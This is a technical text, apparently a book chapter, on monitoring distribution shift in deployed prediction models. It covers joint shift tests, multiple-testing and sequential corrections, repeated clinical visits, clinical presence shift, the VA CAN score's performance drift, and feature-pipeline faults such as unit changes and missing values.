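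The tolerance test can miss a shift confined to a few bins. If only two bins move, by 2.5 points each, both exceed the tolerance but the statistic is just 250. A team worried about a particular group should test that group's share separately.

### Changes that no single feature shows

The earlier readmission example had two features, diabetes and kidney disease. Suppose that the two conditions now occur together more often.

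| Patients | Source share | Target share |
|---|---|---|
| Neither condition | 40% | 60% |
| Diabetes only | 25% | 5% |
| Kidney disease only | 25% | 5% |
| Both conditions | 10% | 30% |

In both samples, 35% of patients have diabetes and 35% have kidney disease. Per-feature tests therefore detect no change, however many rows there are, although PSI across the four combinations of the two conditions is 0.94. The change also makes the additive model from that example underestimate average risk. It still predicts 29%, but the true average has risen to 33% because patients with both conditions have a 60% risk.

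The average prediction would not reveal this shift either. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) similarly warn in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that changes in two features of a credit model can push the average predicted risk in opposite directions and cancel out. A histogram of the scores would help, since the share of patients with the highest score triples.

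A domain classifier can test all the features together. An analyst labels the source rows 0 and the target rows 1, trains a classifier to predict that label, and measures its AUROC on rows held out from training. An AUROC of 0.5 means the classifier does no better than chance. In the running example, the best possible classifier gives group B the higher score. Half of the target rows are in group B and 90% of the source rows are outside it, so the AUROC is (0.5 + 0.9) / 2 = 0.70. For the four combinations above, the best possible AUROC is 0.73.

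Whether the change is detected depends on the type of classifier. Logistic regression without an interaction term would stay at 0.5 on the four combinations, because neither condition alone distinguishes the samples. A tree that splits twice can separate them, although the first split does not improve the separation on its own.

With no shift, the standard error of the AUROC is about √[(n + m + 1) / (12nm)], where n and m now count the held-out rows. With 200 rows from each sample, it is 0.029, so an AUROC above roughly 0.55 is significant at the 5% level. With 20,000 from each, 0.505 is enough. An analyst should therefore report the AUROC as well as whether it is significant. The analyst also has to remove admission dates and record numbers before training the classifier, because they can separate old rows from new ones almost perfectly even when the patients have not changed. The same classifier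 can later supply importance weights.

Maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD, compares the samples without training a classifier. It needs a kernel k(x, x′), a function that measures how similar two rows are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − x′‖² / 2h²), where h sets the distance at which rows stop counting as similar. Then

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(z, z′)] − 2E[k(x, z)],

where x and x′ are source rows and z and z′ are target rows. If the samples come from the same distribution, rows are as similar across samples as within them, and MMD² is zero. For groups A and B, let the kernel be 1 for two patients in the same group and 0 otherwise. The average similarity is 0.82 within the source, 0.5 within the target and 0.5 across the two, so MMD² = 0.82 + 0.5 − 1 = 0.32.

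To test whether such a value could be due to chance, the analyst pools the rows, shuffles the source and target labels many times and recomputes MMD² after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the recomputed values are at least as large as the original, the result is significant at the 5% level.

Ba considers MMD the method of choice for continuous features. In a wide table, however, a change in two columns may barely affect distances calculated over two hundred columns. MMD is also slow on large samples because it compares pairs of rows, and two samples of 20,000 rows contain about 800 million pairs. A domain classifier scales better and can show which features separate the samples, so it is usually the more practical joint test for a wide table.

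### Two hundred features, every week

At a 5% alarm level, 200 unchanged features produce ten false alarms on average. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.95²⁰⁰, or more than 99.99%.

The Bonferroni correction divides the alarm level by the number of tests, here 0.05 / 200 = 0.00025. This limits the chance of any false alarm to 5%, even if the features are correlated, but it makes real shifts harder to detect. With 2,000 rows per sample, the threshold for the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rises from 0.043 to 0.067.

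The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict than Bonferroni. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, compares the k-th with 0.05 × k / 200, and flags every feature up to the last one whose p-value is below its threshold. Suppose the five smallest p-values are 0.00001, 0.0004, 0.0006, 0.0009 and 0.004. Their thresholds are 0.00025, 0.0005, 0.00075, 0.001 and 0.00125. If no later p-value is below its own threshold, the procedure flags four features, whereas Bonferroni would flag only the first. For independent tests, the procedure keeps the expected proportion of false alarms among the flagged features to at most 5%.

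Neither correction accounts for repeating the tests every week. Ba calculates that a single test run weekly at the 5% level has a 93% chance of at least one false alarm in 52 weeks, if the weeks are independent. A sequential test controls false alarms over the whole series of weekly checks.

The simplest approach is to divide the 5% unequally among the looks. For example, look t can have an alarm level of 0.0304 / t², and these levels never add up to more than 0.05, however long monitoring continues. But late changes become hard to detect, because the level falls to 0.0003 at the tenth look and about 0.00001 at the fifty-second.

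A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, is better at finding small shifts that persist. Let z_t be the rise in a feature's mean in week t, divided by its standard error. The team updates

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − 0.5)

each week and raises an alarm when S_t exceeds 5. If the weeks are independent, this gives a false alarm about once every 940 weeks on average. A lasting rise of one standard error triggers an alarm after about ten weeks. A separate test each week with the same false-alarm rate would need z_t to exceed 3.07, and would take about a year on average to detect the same rise. A second sum with the sign of z_t reversed covers falls in the mean, and doubles the rate of false alarms.

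### Monitoring attributions instead of features

Many features can change without affecting the predictions. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (Mougan Navarro, 2025) proposes monitoring feature attributions, which divide each prediction into contributions from the individual features. It defines explanation shift as a difference between the attributions for the training data and those for new data.

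Shapley values are a common form of attribution. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value of feature j is

β_j × (x_j − mean of x_j),

where β_j is the feature's coefficient and the mean comes from the source data. Suppose age has a coefficient of 0.1 on the log-odds scale and patients become ten years older on average. The mean attribution for age rises from 0 to 1. If the hospital also renumbers its wards and the ward number has a coefficient of zero, its attribution stays at zero. A test on raw features would flag both changes, whereas a test on attributions flags only the one that affects the model's output.

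Mougan Navarro reports that explanation shift was a more sensitive indicator of changes in model behaviour than methods based on distribution shift, in both synthetic and real data. But a model's behaviour can change without its accuracy falling. If the risk really does rise by 0.1 log-odds a year, the model remains correct for the older patients although their attributions have changed. Attributions also do not reflect changes in a feature that the model does not use, even if that feature would have shown that a new kind of patient had arrived.

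Faust and colleagues use a simpler method. They list each feature's importance to the original model beside its test result, so that staff can investigate the important features first. But a feature's importance depends on the mix of groups in the source data. A feature that matters only for group B may look unimportant when group B is a tenth of the source data, but matter far more when group B is half of the target data.

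### Responding to an alarm

At Mayo Clinic, four members of the development team take month-long turns monitoring the palliative care model. They check the platform on Mondays and Thursdays, and each check takes five to ten minutes if nothing is wrong. The person who built the model is not in the rotation because their main task is to retrain it when necessary.

The platform also shows standardised differences, which divide the change in a feature's mean by its standard deviation. These are useful because the model runs about 80,000 times a day, enough for significance tests to flag very small changes. If every run counted as an independent row, a two-week window would hold 1.12 million rows, and with a training sample of the same size, a Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic of only 0.002 would be significant. Many runs concern the same inpatients, so the p-values would also exaggerate the evidence.

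The team uses four colours to inform clinical staff of the tool's status. Blue means normal operation, and green means a minor change to the display. Yellow means the tool may perform less well, for example because the scores are a day old, and clinicians decide whether to use it. Red means they should stop using it until the team has fixed the problem, for example when a feature is missing altogether.

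One alarm at Mayo concerned a gradual fall in troponin tests, which doctors use to detect heart damage. The hospital had adopted a new laboratory code that was not in the training data, so the model stopped receiving some of the results. The team fixed this by mapping the new code to the old feature. Retraining on the incomplete records would have adapted the model to a fault in the data.

Du Pisanie and colleagues stress that measures of population stability cannot distinguish a change in the customers from a change in how a feature is measured. In their example, a new lender checks everyone's credit record for marketing. Every customer then has one more credit enquiry and looks riskier to the model, although nobody's risk has changed. Investigators should therefore check codes, units and missing values before they consider correcting the model for a new population.

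Even a real change in p(x) does not show that the model has become less accurate. Nguyen and colleagues warn that tests which ignore the labels can raise alarms for benign shifts. Tests for harm are designed to separate benign shifts from harmful ones.

A model can also become less accurate without triggering an alarm, because p(y|x) can change while p(x) stays the same. Du Pisanie and Visagie describe an economic downturn that raises the risk of default at a given credit score without changing how many customers have each score. The PSI of the scores would stay near zero, but the model would underestimate the risk of default.

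## Records with repeated clinical visits

A clinical table often has one row per visit, so a patient who attends ten times contributes ten rows. These rows resemble each other and provide less information than ten rows from ten different people. The number of visits also depends on how ill patients are and how their doctors work, so the mix of rows can change even if the patients stay the same.

### How much evidence repeated visits carry

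Suppose every patient has m visits. Let ρ be the within-patient correlation, which is the share of a feature's variance that comes from differences between patients. The average of the feature over n visits then has the variance

(σ² / n) × [1 + (m − 1)ρ],

where σ² is the variance of a single visit's value. Statisticians call the factor in brackets the design effect. The investigators in *The Kids FACE FEARS Pragmatic Randomized Trial* planned four assessments per child, assumed a correlation of 0.5, and so multiplied their sample size by 2.5.

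With ten visits per patient and a within-patient correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5, so 5,000 visits by 500 patients count as about 909 independent rows. More visits by the same patients would hardly help, because 500 patients can never count as more than 500 / 0.5 = 1,000 independent rows.

A test that ignores the correlation between a patient's visits raises too many false alarms. Suppose a team compares 5,000 visits by 500 source patients with 5,000 visits by 500 other patients from an unchanged population. If the team treats the visits as independent, it underestimates the standard error by a factor of √5.5, or 2.3, and a test of the mean at the 5% level raises a false alarm about 40% of the time. For PSI with ten bins, accounting for the correlation raises the threshold that PSI exceeds by chance 5% of the time from 0.007 to about 0.037, if the design effect is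 similar in every bin.

The within-patient correlation ρ differs between features. Birth year never changes, so ρ is 1 and the 5,000 visits count as only 500 rows. Pulse can vary almost as much within a patient as between patients, so its design effect is much smaller. Even a tiny correlation matters in large clusters, such as all the patients of one hospital. According to a calculation in *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials*, a correlation of 0.01 more than triples the standard error when each cluster has 1,000 members.

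Patients rarely have equal numbers of visits. *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials* gives the design effect for unequal clusters as

1 + [(1 + CV²) × m̄ − 1]ρ,

where m̄ is the mean number of visits and CV is their standard deviation divided by that mean. If both the mean and the standard deviation are 10, the design effect is 10.5. The 5,000 visits now count as 476 rows, fewer than the number of patients, because a few frequent attenders dominate the average.

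When the same patients supply both samples, a test that assumes independent rows makes the opposite error and misses shifts it should find. If 500 people each have ten visits before a certain date and ten after, the stable differences between them cancel out when the two periods are compared. If any two visits by the same person have a correlation of ρ = 0.5, however far apart they are, the variance of the change in the mean is half what the test assumes.

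### Splitting and resampling by patient

Correlated visits can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In *The need to approximate the use-case in clinical machine learning*, Saeb, Lonini and colleagues (2017) imagine four people who each walk at a constant speed. The two healthy people walk at 1.0 and 0.4 metres per second, and the two with Parkinson's disease walk at 0.6 and 0.2. If each person has ten records and the developers split the records at random, a model can learn that 0.4 means healthy and score 100%, but its accuracy is about 50% on people outside the training data. Saeb and colleagues recommend splitting by patient if the model will be used on new patients, and by time if it will predict the future of patients already in the training data.

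In *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning*, Datta and Miranda Soberanis (2026) found the problem again when they reanalysed 195 voice recordings from 32 people, 24 of whom had Parkinson's disease. Their model had an AUROC of 0.892 when they split the data by recording and 0.693 when they kept each person's recordings on the same side of the split. The 95% interval for the difference was wide (0.087 to 0.330) because only eight people were healthy. In a second dataset, with about 140 recordings from each of 42 patients, a model of disease severity did no better for new patients than predicting the average.

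They also warn about GroupKFold in scikit-learn, a widely used Python library. It keeps each patient's rows together but assigns patients to folds by their number of rows, so shuffling the rows first does not change the splits. Ten shuffles of the voice data gave ten identical splits. An analyst who averages over such repeats will think the result is far more stable than it is. StratifiedGroupKFold with shuffling switched on does produce different splits.

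A deployed model usually makes predictions for both new and returning patients, always at later dates than the training data. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained models on earlier years at two German hospitals and tested them on later years, with no patient in both sets. This design estimates performance for new patients. Estimating performance for returning patients requires a second test set of later visits by people in the training data. If the model errs on 10% of visits by returning patients and 20% of visits by new ones, and returning patients make up 70% of visits, the expected overall error is 13%.

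A split by time also needs a gap between the training and test visits. If the label is readmission within 90 days, nobody knows the label of a visit on 1 December until the end of February, so the training visits should end 90 days before the test period begins. Benchmarks have started to include such splits. *TabPFN-3.5* matched the best baselines on the smaller grouped datasets of BeyondArena, a benchmark from *Beyond IID* (2026).

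The data for a domain classifier should also be split by patient. Suppose the source and target patients are different people from the same population. If the analyst splits their visits at random, the classifier can learn that a certain height and birth year belong to a source patient, and then label that patient's held-out visits as source. Its AUROC will be well above 0.5 even though no shift has occurred.

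Confidence intervals should come from resampling whole patients. *Uncertainty aware prediction from incomplete clinical records* (2026) uses this approach for 10,302 predictions about 3,434 people. In each round, the analyst draws patients with replacement and takes all the rows of every patient drawn. The error rate for the round is

Σ k_i u_i / Σ k_i v_i,

where k_i is the number of times patient i was drawn, u_i the number of wrong predictions for that patient and v_i the number of predictions. Suppose three patients have 0 errors in 1 visit, 1 error in 4 and 5 errors in 5, for an overall rate of 60%. A round that draws the second patient once and the third twice gives (1 + 5 + 5) / (4 + 5 + 5) = 79%. Repeating this a few thousand times and taking the middle 95% of the results gives the interval. If a patient has visits in both source and target, the analyst carries both sets along together,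 which also handles the cancelling described above.

For a single feature, Sprünken, Mertens and Konietschke (2024) present a rank-based test that allows several correlated values per patient in *A General Framework for the Multiple Nonparametric Behrens–Fisher Problem With Dependent Replicates*. The test estimates the AUROC of that feature used alone as a domain classifier.

### When the visit mix changes

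Resampling by patient corrects the estimated precision of a comparison, but it does not correct for a change in the mix of visits, which can alter the relationship between the features and the label. Suppose patients with a certain laboratory value have a 20% risk of admission at a first visit and a 10% risk at a follow-up, after treatment has begun. In the source data, 80% of the visits with this value are first visits, so the observed risk is 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 10% = 18%. If the clinic takes on more long-term patients and the share of first visits falls to 30%, the observed risk becomes 0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 10% = 13%.

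If the table has no column for the type of visit, this is concept shift, because the same laboratory value now goes with a lower risk. In symbols, with v for the type of visit,

p(y|x) = Σ p(v|x) p(y|x, v),

where the sum runs over the types of visit. The risk for each type, p(y|x, v), has stayed the same, but p(v|x) has changed and has taken p(y|x) with it.

Adding v to the features makes the same change a covariate shift again. First visits get an importance weight of 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375 and follow-ups get 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5. The weighted source risk is 0.8 × 0.375 × 20% + 0.2 × 3.5 × 10% = 13%, which matches the target. Without v, the weights depend only on how common the laboratory value is, so the estimate for patients with that value stays at 18%. Weighting reduces precision, since 1,000 source visits with these weights have an effective sample size of 390, even before accounting for correlation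 within patients.

A flag for first visits may not be enough, because the number of earlier visits, the time since the last one and the reason for the appointment can each help predict risk. The history also has to mean the same thing in source and target. If a hospital replaces its record system and does not transfer the old visits, patients with ten years of treatment will appear new. A type of visit that did not exist in the source, such as a video consultation, has no source rows to weight.

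### Who gets measured

The number of rows a patient contributes is related to the outcome. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied 10,000 patients who had received anaesthesia. Patients in class 4 of the anaesthetists' physical status scale, who have severe disease, had laboratory results on 5.05 times as many days as the healthy patients in class 1.

Sicker patients tend to come more often, so a table of visits over-represents them. If 90 patients come once a year and each have a 5% risk, and 10 come ten times a year and each have a 30% risk, the average risk is 7.5% per patient but 18% per visit. If the clinic halves the number of appointments for the second group, the average per visit drops to 14%, although no patient's risk has changed. A model that runs an alert at every visit should be judged per visit, while one used for a programme that enrols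 each person once should be judged per patient, by giving each visit a weight of one over that patient's number of visits.

Lübberstedt, Braitsch and colleagues (2026) took a cruder approach in *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, re-evaluating one outcome with a cap on the number of laboratory sequences per patient. They also computed intervals by resampling patients.

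Requiring complete records also selects patients by severity. *Prognostic value of 48-h reassessment of a laboratory-derived frailty index* kept only 328 of 722 eligible intensive care patients in its external evaluation, mainly because the others had too few laboratory results. The remaining patients were sicker and more likely to die. A model validated on them has hardly been tested on patients whose doctors saw no reason to order more tests.

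Labels can also depend on measurement. *Predicting 12- and 24-month documented CKD progression from routine laboratory data* counts a patient's kidney disease as worse only if the hospital's records show it. The evaluation excluded 43.0% of eligible patients at 12 months and 65.3% at 24 months because they had neither a recorded event nor a late enough kidney test. A team collecting its first target labels can likewise lack labels for patients who don't return. If patients who feel unwell are more likely to return, the labelled rows will overstate the target's risk, and the team could mistake this for concept shift. If the decision to return depends only on recorded features, p(y|x) among the returning patients is still correct.

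### Clinical presence shift

Jeanselme, Martin and colleagues (2025) use "clinical presence" in *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* to mean the process that determines when staff see a patient and what they record. In a clinical presence shift, this process changes but the patients' underlying condition does not. Both the distribution of the recorded features and the relationship between those features and the label can then change, so covariate shift and concept shift can occur together.

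Suppose that out of 1,000 patients, doctors suspect a heart attack in 100, of whom 30% have had one. Among the other 900, the rate is 2%. On weekdays every suspected patient gets a troponin test, so patients with "no result" in the troponin column have a 2% risk. At weekends the laboratory can test only half of the suspected patients, so the "no result" group grows to 950, of whom 15 + 18 = 33, or 3.5%, have had a heart attack. If the table records the symptoms that made the doctors suspicious, the model can still distinguish the untested patients who were suspected cases from those who were not.

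Jeanselme and colleagues tested such a shift on 31,692 intensive care patients, using laboratory tests from the first 24 hours to predict survival. They trained each model once on weekday admissions and once on weekend admissions, with equal numbers of patients, and compared the two versions on other weekend admissions. The difference in C-index, which adapts AUROC to survival times, was 0.016 for a model that ignored the timing and choice of tests and 0.011 for their own model, which also learns to predict when the next tests will take place and which ones they will be.

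They conclude that ignoring clinical presence makes models transfer less well, but their evidence is thin. The two differences have standard deviations of 0.012 and 0.009, and as absolute differences, they would be above zero even if the models were equally good. A simpler model that received the gaps between tests and the missing results as extra features also scored 0.011. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues took the opposite approach and removed features such as tests that doctors order only for high-risk patients. This protects a model from changes in ordering habits but discards information that may predict well while those habits last.

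### Treatment prompted by the model

Jeanselme and colleagues also note that adopting a prediction model can alter clinical presence. Doctors may examine flagged patients more often, and they may treat them differently, which changes the outcome itself.

Suppose a model correctly gives a group of patients a 40% risk of admission. Nurses then call these patients every week, which lowers the risk to 24% for those they reach. If they reach three quarters of the group, the observed rate is 0.75 × 24% + 0.25 × 40% = 28%. The model now seems to overestimate the risk, although 40% is still the correct risk without the calls. If the hospital retrains the model on the new records, it will predict 28%. If the calling programme accepts only patients above 30%, the calls will then stop and the risk will return to 40%.

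Nurses call some flagged patients after the model makes its prediction, so the calls cannot be an input to that prediction. But the hospital can record the calls and compare flagged patients who received one with those who did not. This comparison is fair only if the nurses did not choose whom to call based on signs of illness missing from the records.

### The Veterans Affairs risk score

The largest study of these problems examines the Care Assessment Needs (CAN) score, which the US Veterans Health Administration uses to find high-risk primary care patients. The version studied is a logistic regression that predicts hospital admission or death within 90 days. Its developers trained it on records from 2016, and the agency deployed it in January 2019. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated the scores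 for 27.8 million observations of 7.2 million veterans. They used one score per veteran per year, from December, and the outcome as of the following March. They computed confidence intervals by resampling veterans, keeping each veteran's observations together.

The table shows their yearly results. Flagged patients are those at or above the 90th percentile of risk, and positive predictive value is the share of them who went on to have the outcome.

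| Score from December | Mean predicted risk | Observed outcomes | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

From the first year to the last, the false positive rate rose from 8.5% to 8.8%, which meant about 18,300 more false positives. AUROC remained stable, but predictions became miscalibrated for patients with the highest predicted risk. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues had found a similar pattern in Germany, where AUROC did not change significantly but calibration shifted for delirium and sepsis.

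Kolla and colleagues found a marked shift in 19 covariates, using a standardised difference of 0.1 as the threshold. Diagnoses and prescriptions barely changed. Many of the shifted covariates describe contact with the health service, such as office visits, telephone consultations and days in hospital, or whether a patient had a recent albumin result. That looks like clinical presence shift, especially as the average number of chronic conditions stayed almost the same. When they retrained the model on the 2016 data without the shifted covariates, its performance declined just as much.

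Simple arithmetic explains much of this failure. The score is a percentile rank, so it always flags about 10% of patients, and

positive predictive value = sensitivity × outcome rate / share flagged.

Sensitivity was about 48% in both 2016 and 2020. The formula gives a positive predictive value of 18% at an outcome rate of 3.76%, and 14% at 2.97%. The fall in positive predictive value is therefore almost entirely due to the lower outcome rate. Removing features could have prevented it only if that had made the model rank patients better than before.

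The yearly totals also suggest that covariate shift was not the only change. If the model's predictions had equalled the true probabilities and p(y|x) had stayed fixed, the mean prediction would have followed the outcome rate through any change in the mix of patients. Instead, the mean prediction was the same in 2020 as in 2016, while the outcome rate had fallen by a fifth. Kolla and colleagues do not draw this inference, and they state that they did not quantify changes in the relationship between inputs and outcomes.

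A misspecified model could produce such a gap under pure covariate shift, if the patient mix moved towards people whose risk the model overestimates. This is probably not the main explanation, because the gap opened between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019, but most of the covariate shift came in the following year. Some doubt remains because Kolla and colleagues do not report the shifts from 2018 to 2019 separately.

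The timing also raises doubts about the pandemic as the main cause. Outcomes for the December 2019 scores ran only to March 2020, so most of that period came before the pandemic disrupted American hospitals. Changes in admission practice, changes in the recording of outcomes, or extra care prompted by the score could also have lowered the rate. The agency deployed this version of the score in January 2019, although older versions already existed, and a veteran whom extra care keeps out of hospital counts as a false positive. Among flagged patients who received a palliative care visit, the share of false positives rose from 61% for the 2018 scores to 69% for the 2020 scores, but the study cannot show how many of them would otherwise have been admitted. Formally decomposing the decline would require the individual records.

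*Cross-Site Predictions of Readmission After Psychiatric Hospitalization With Mood or Psychotic Disorders* reports that models generally did worse at a new hospital and that correcting for covariate shift, by weighting for the different mix of patients, hardly helped. Unrecorded differences between the hospitals or poorly estimated weights could explain why the correction had so little effect.

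## Changes in industrial feature pipelines

Companies use programs to compute most of their features from logs and other tables. If a program or one of its inputs changes, a feature's distribution can shift even if the customers stay the same.

### From raw event to served row

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of a music streaming service that predicts which subscribers will not renew. Whenever someone plays a song, the app logs an event with a user identifier and a time. The pipeline joins these events to other tables, such as a profile table with the user's age and country. It then aggregates them over a window, such as the last seven days, and maps payment codes to payment types. Finally, it fills gaps with default values, for example zero plays for a user with no matching events, and passes the resulting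 row to the model.

Developers often write a feature pipeline twice. One version computes training features from historical tables, and the other computes the same features within milliseconds when the model makes a prediction. Differences between the two are called training-serving skew. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMLDB*, describe a fraud model at the American bank Varo for which "account balance" meant the current balance in serving but the previous day's balance in training. If a thief empties an account that held $2,000 yesterday, the training row shows $2,000 and the served row shows $0. In the researchers' experience, checking that the two versions agree can take several months or even a year.

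The anti-money-laundering system in *KONTOGRAPH* (2026) compiles one specification of its 29 features into three programs, for historical, streaming and live data, and tests that they agree. For a transaction at time t, the specification also defines a window of length W to include events from t − W up to but not including t. If the serving code also counted the transaction it was scoring, every customer's total would be one too high, and a first-time customer would have a count of 1 where the training data had 0.

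The same feature code can produce different values in training and in production if the data differ. Suppose a user finishes a video at 11:58 but the event reaches the database at 12:10. A prediction at 12:00 cannot use the event, but a training row rebuilt the next day will include it unless the pipeline also checks arrival times. *USDB* (2026), which describes ByteDance's storage for recommendation models, reports that models frequently improved in offline training and then did worse in live tests, largely because the user histories differed. *Versioned Late Materialization for Ultra-Long Sequence Training in Recommendation Systems at Scale* (2026) explains the standard remedy, which is to save the features at prediction time and train on those, although this takes a lot of storage.

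Training-serving skew can exist from the first day of deployment. A monitor that compares this month's served rows with last month's will never detect it, so the team also needs to compare served rows with the training data.

### Which changes preserve the label relationship

| Change | Example | Label relationship |
|---|---|---|
| New customer channel | A lender launches a phone app | Usually the same, if the features capture how app customers differ |
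| Wider eligibility | The lender lowers its minimum income | Usually the same, but the source has no rows below the old minimum |
| New unit | Income arrives in thousands | Different, because 40 now means 40,000 |
| Redefined field | "Income" changes from before tax to after tax | Different, because the same figure now describes a higher earner |
| Stale join | The table of recent payments stops updating | Different, because "no missed payments" may be a month old |
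| New default | Missing income becomes 30,000 instead of 0 | Different, because 30,000 now includes people with unknown income |

The last four changes affect how the pipeline records a person. Write x for the true value and x* for the recorded one. If the recording process depends only on x, then

p(y|x*) = Σ p(x|x*) p(y|x),

where the sum runs over the true values that could lie behind x*. The relationship p(y|x) between the true value and the label may be perfectly stable. But the model uses x*, and a pipeline fault changes p(x|x*), the mix of people behind each recorded value.

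Suppose the streaming service has 1,000 users. Of these, 100 played nothing last week and have a 60% chance of leaving, and the other 900 have a 10% chance. Then a join fails for a random half of all users, and the pipeline fills in zero plays for them. The group with zero recorded plays grows from 100 to 550. The model still predicts a 60% chance of leaving for everyone in this group, but only 105 of them (60 + 45), or 19%, leave.

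Importance weighting would make the error worse. The share of users with zero plays rises from 10% to 55%, so their rows get a weight of 5.5 and the others a weight of 0.5. The weighted source data give an expected departure rate of 0.55 × 60% + 0.45 × 10% = 37.5%, but the true rate is still 15%.

Leest and colleagues found the same problem when they set the activity features to zero for half of the rows in a real subscription dataset. They used weighting to estimate the model's F1 score, which combines positive predictive value and sensitivity. The estimate was off by 0.16 on average, while assuming no change gave an average error of 0.09. When they changed the mix of users instead, the weighted estimate was off by 0.01.

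### Glucose in the wrong unit

American laboratories report glucose in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), while many other countries use millimoles per litre (mmol/L). Dividing a mg/dL value by 18 converts it to mmol/L, so 126 mg/dL, a common threshold for diagnosing diabetes, becomes 7.0 mmol/L.

Suppose a tree model learned splits at 70, 100 and 125 mg/dL. A reading of 126 is above all three, but the same reading in mmol/L is 7.0, which is below all three, so the model treats a patient with probable diabetes as one with dangerously low blood sugar. Even a reading of 600 mg/dL becomes 33.3 and ends up in the same leaf, so the feature can no longer distinguish any of these patients. In a logistic regression with a coefficient of 0.02 per mg/dL, the drop from 126 to 7 lowers the log-odds by 2.38, which turns a predicted risk of 50% into 8.5%.

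The source data contain hardly any readings near 7, so there is almost nothing to reweight. Where the recorded values do overlap, reweighting matches the wrong patients, because a value between 20 and 33 meant very low glucose in the source data but now means a true reading between 360 and 600 mg/dL. Multiplying the new values by 18 before they reach the model fixes the problem. Retraining on the mixed values would be a poor substitute unless a column recorded the unit.

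A distribution test can miss a change of units. If one of fifty equally large clinics changes units, the Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic rises by at most about 0.02, too little to trigger an alarm with 2,000 rows per sample. A rule that rejects readings below 20 mg/dL would catch every affected reading whose true value is under 360 mg/dL.

### An offset that AUROC misses

Smaller measurement errors leave values within the plausible range. *How data drift impacts the safety and interpretability of machine learning models* (Leung, Duckworth and colleagues, 2026) simulates such errors for a boosted-tree model that predicts whether a person with type 1 diabetes will have a glucose level below 70 mg/dL within the next hour. The data came from 225 adults whose continuous glucose monitors took a reading every five minutes. On held-out patients, the model had an AUROC of 0.946 and a sensitivity of 0.896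 at a probability threshold of 0.5.

They then added 20 mg/dL to the readings behind 100,000 test rows, recomputed the features and kept the original labels. AUROC showed no notable drop, but sensitivity fell significantly. For example, suppose an alarm sounds whenever the recorded level is below 90. With the offset, a person at 75 is recorded at 95 and gets no warning. But everyone's reading rises by the same amount, so their ranking and the AUROC stay the same.

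Leung and colleagues classify the offset as concept drift, which fits the definition used here because a recorded 95 now carries the same risk as a true 75. The offset also changed which rows the model scored, because the model makes no prediction for anyone whose recorded level is already below 70. Some of the change in sensitivity may come from this change in the scored rows.

The size of the shift was a poor predictor of harm. Leung and colleagues measured it with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for completely different ones, and averaged it over the 29 features. The average was 0.020 for the offset and 0.042 for periods in which patients' glucose varied widely, yet sensitivity rose during those periods.

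Random noise equal to 5% of each reading produced 0.144, although the distribution of glucose readings hardly changed. This happened because the pipeline computes rates of change. At 100 mg/dL, the noise has a standard deviation of 5 mg/dL, so the noise in the difference between two readings has a standard deviation of √2 × 5 ≈ 7.1 mg/dL. For readings five minutes apart, that adds noise with a standard deviation of 1.4 mg/dL per minute to the computed rate. The study's criterion for highly variable glucose includes a standard deviation above 1.2. The noise put many false sharp drops into the model's inputs, and the model predicted too many episodes of low glucose. Monitoring only the raw sensor values could have missed this.

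### Missing values that look like zeros

*Domain Adaptation under Missingness Shift* (Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton, 2022) uses the motivating example of a healthcare provider whose records marked only 40.5% of 121,329 adults as vaccinated against COVID-19, while public data put the rate for the region between 75.7% and 90.3%. Many people had been vaccinated elsewhere, and a blank in the record could mean either "unvaccinated" or "unknown". If the provider added a question about vaccination to its intake form, the recorded rate would rise suddenly. Zhou and colleagues call such a change in how often values go missing a missingness shift.

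Suppose 80% of patients are vaccinated and have a 1% risk of a severe outcome, compared with 4% for the rest. If the records capture half of the vaccinations, the patients not marked as vaccinated consist of vaccinated patients (40% of the population) and unvaccinated patients (20%), and their average risk is 2%. If a new form captures 95% of vaccinations, only 4% of the population are vaccinated but unmarked, and the average risk for unmarked patients rises to 3.5%, which is concept shift even though no patient's health has changed.

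A column that separates "unknown" from "no" helps. Zhou, Balakrishnan and Lipton prove that a missingness shift is a covariate shift when such indicators are available, provided that the chance of a missing value is constant or depends only on features that are never missing. Overlap still fails if the streaming service's join had never failed before, because the source then contains no rows with the flag "join failed". In that case, the team needs a fallback model that does not use activity.

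Without indicators, correction is still possible if values go missing completely at random and the population is otherwise the same. In the example, the share of marked patients rises from 40% to 76%. Marked patients have a 1% risk in both periods, so they now contribute 0.76 percentage points to the overall risk of 1.6%. The other 0.84 points must come from the 24% who are unmarked, so their risk is 0.84 / 0.24 = 3.5%. The calculation doesn't require target labels or the true vaccination rate. If recording had worsened instead, with the marked share falling from 76% to 40%, the team could delete 1 − 40/76 = 47% of the source marks at random and retrain.

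These methods worked well on simulated faults. On one artificial problem, adjusting a linear model cut its squared error from 1.26 to 0.19 times the variance of the label. But the adjustment worsened predictions of intensive care deaths at one hospital based on data from another. AUROC fell from 0.593 to 0.540 or 0.555, depending on the version of the adjustment. In the opposite direction, it fell from 0.576 to 0.556 or 0.511. Doctors order tests selectively, so the values were probably not missing at random, and the hospitals may have differed in other ways.

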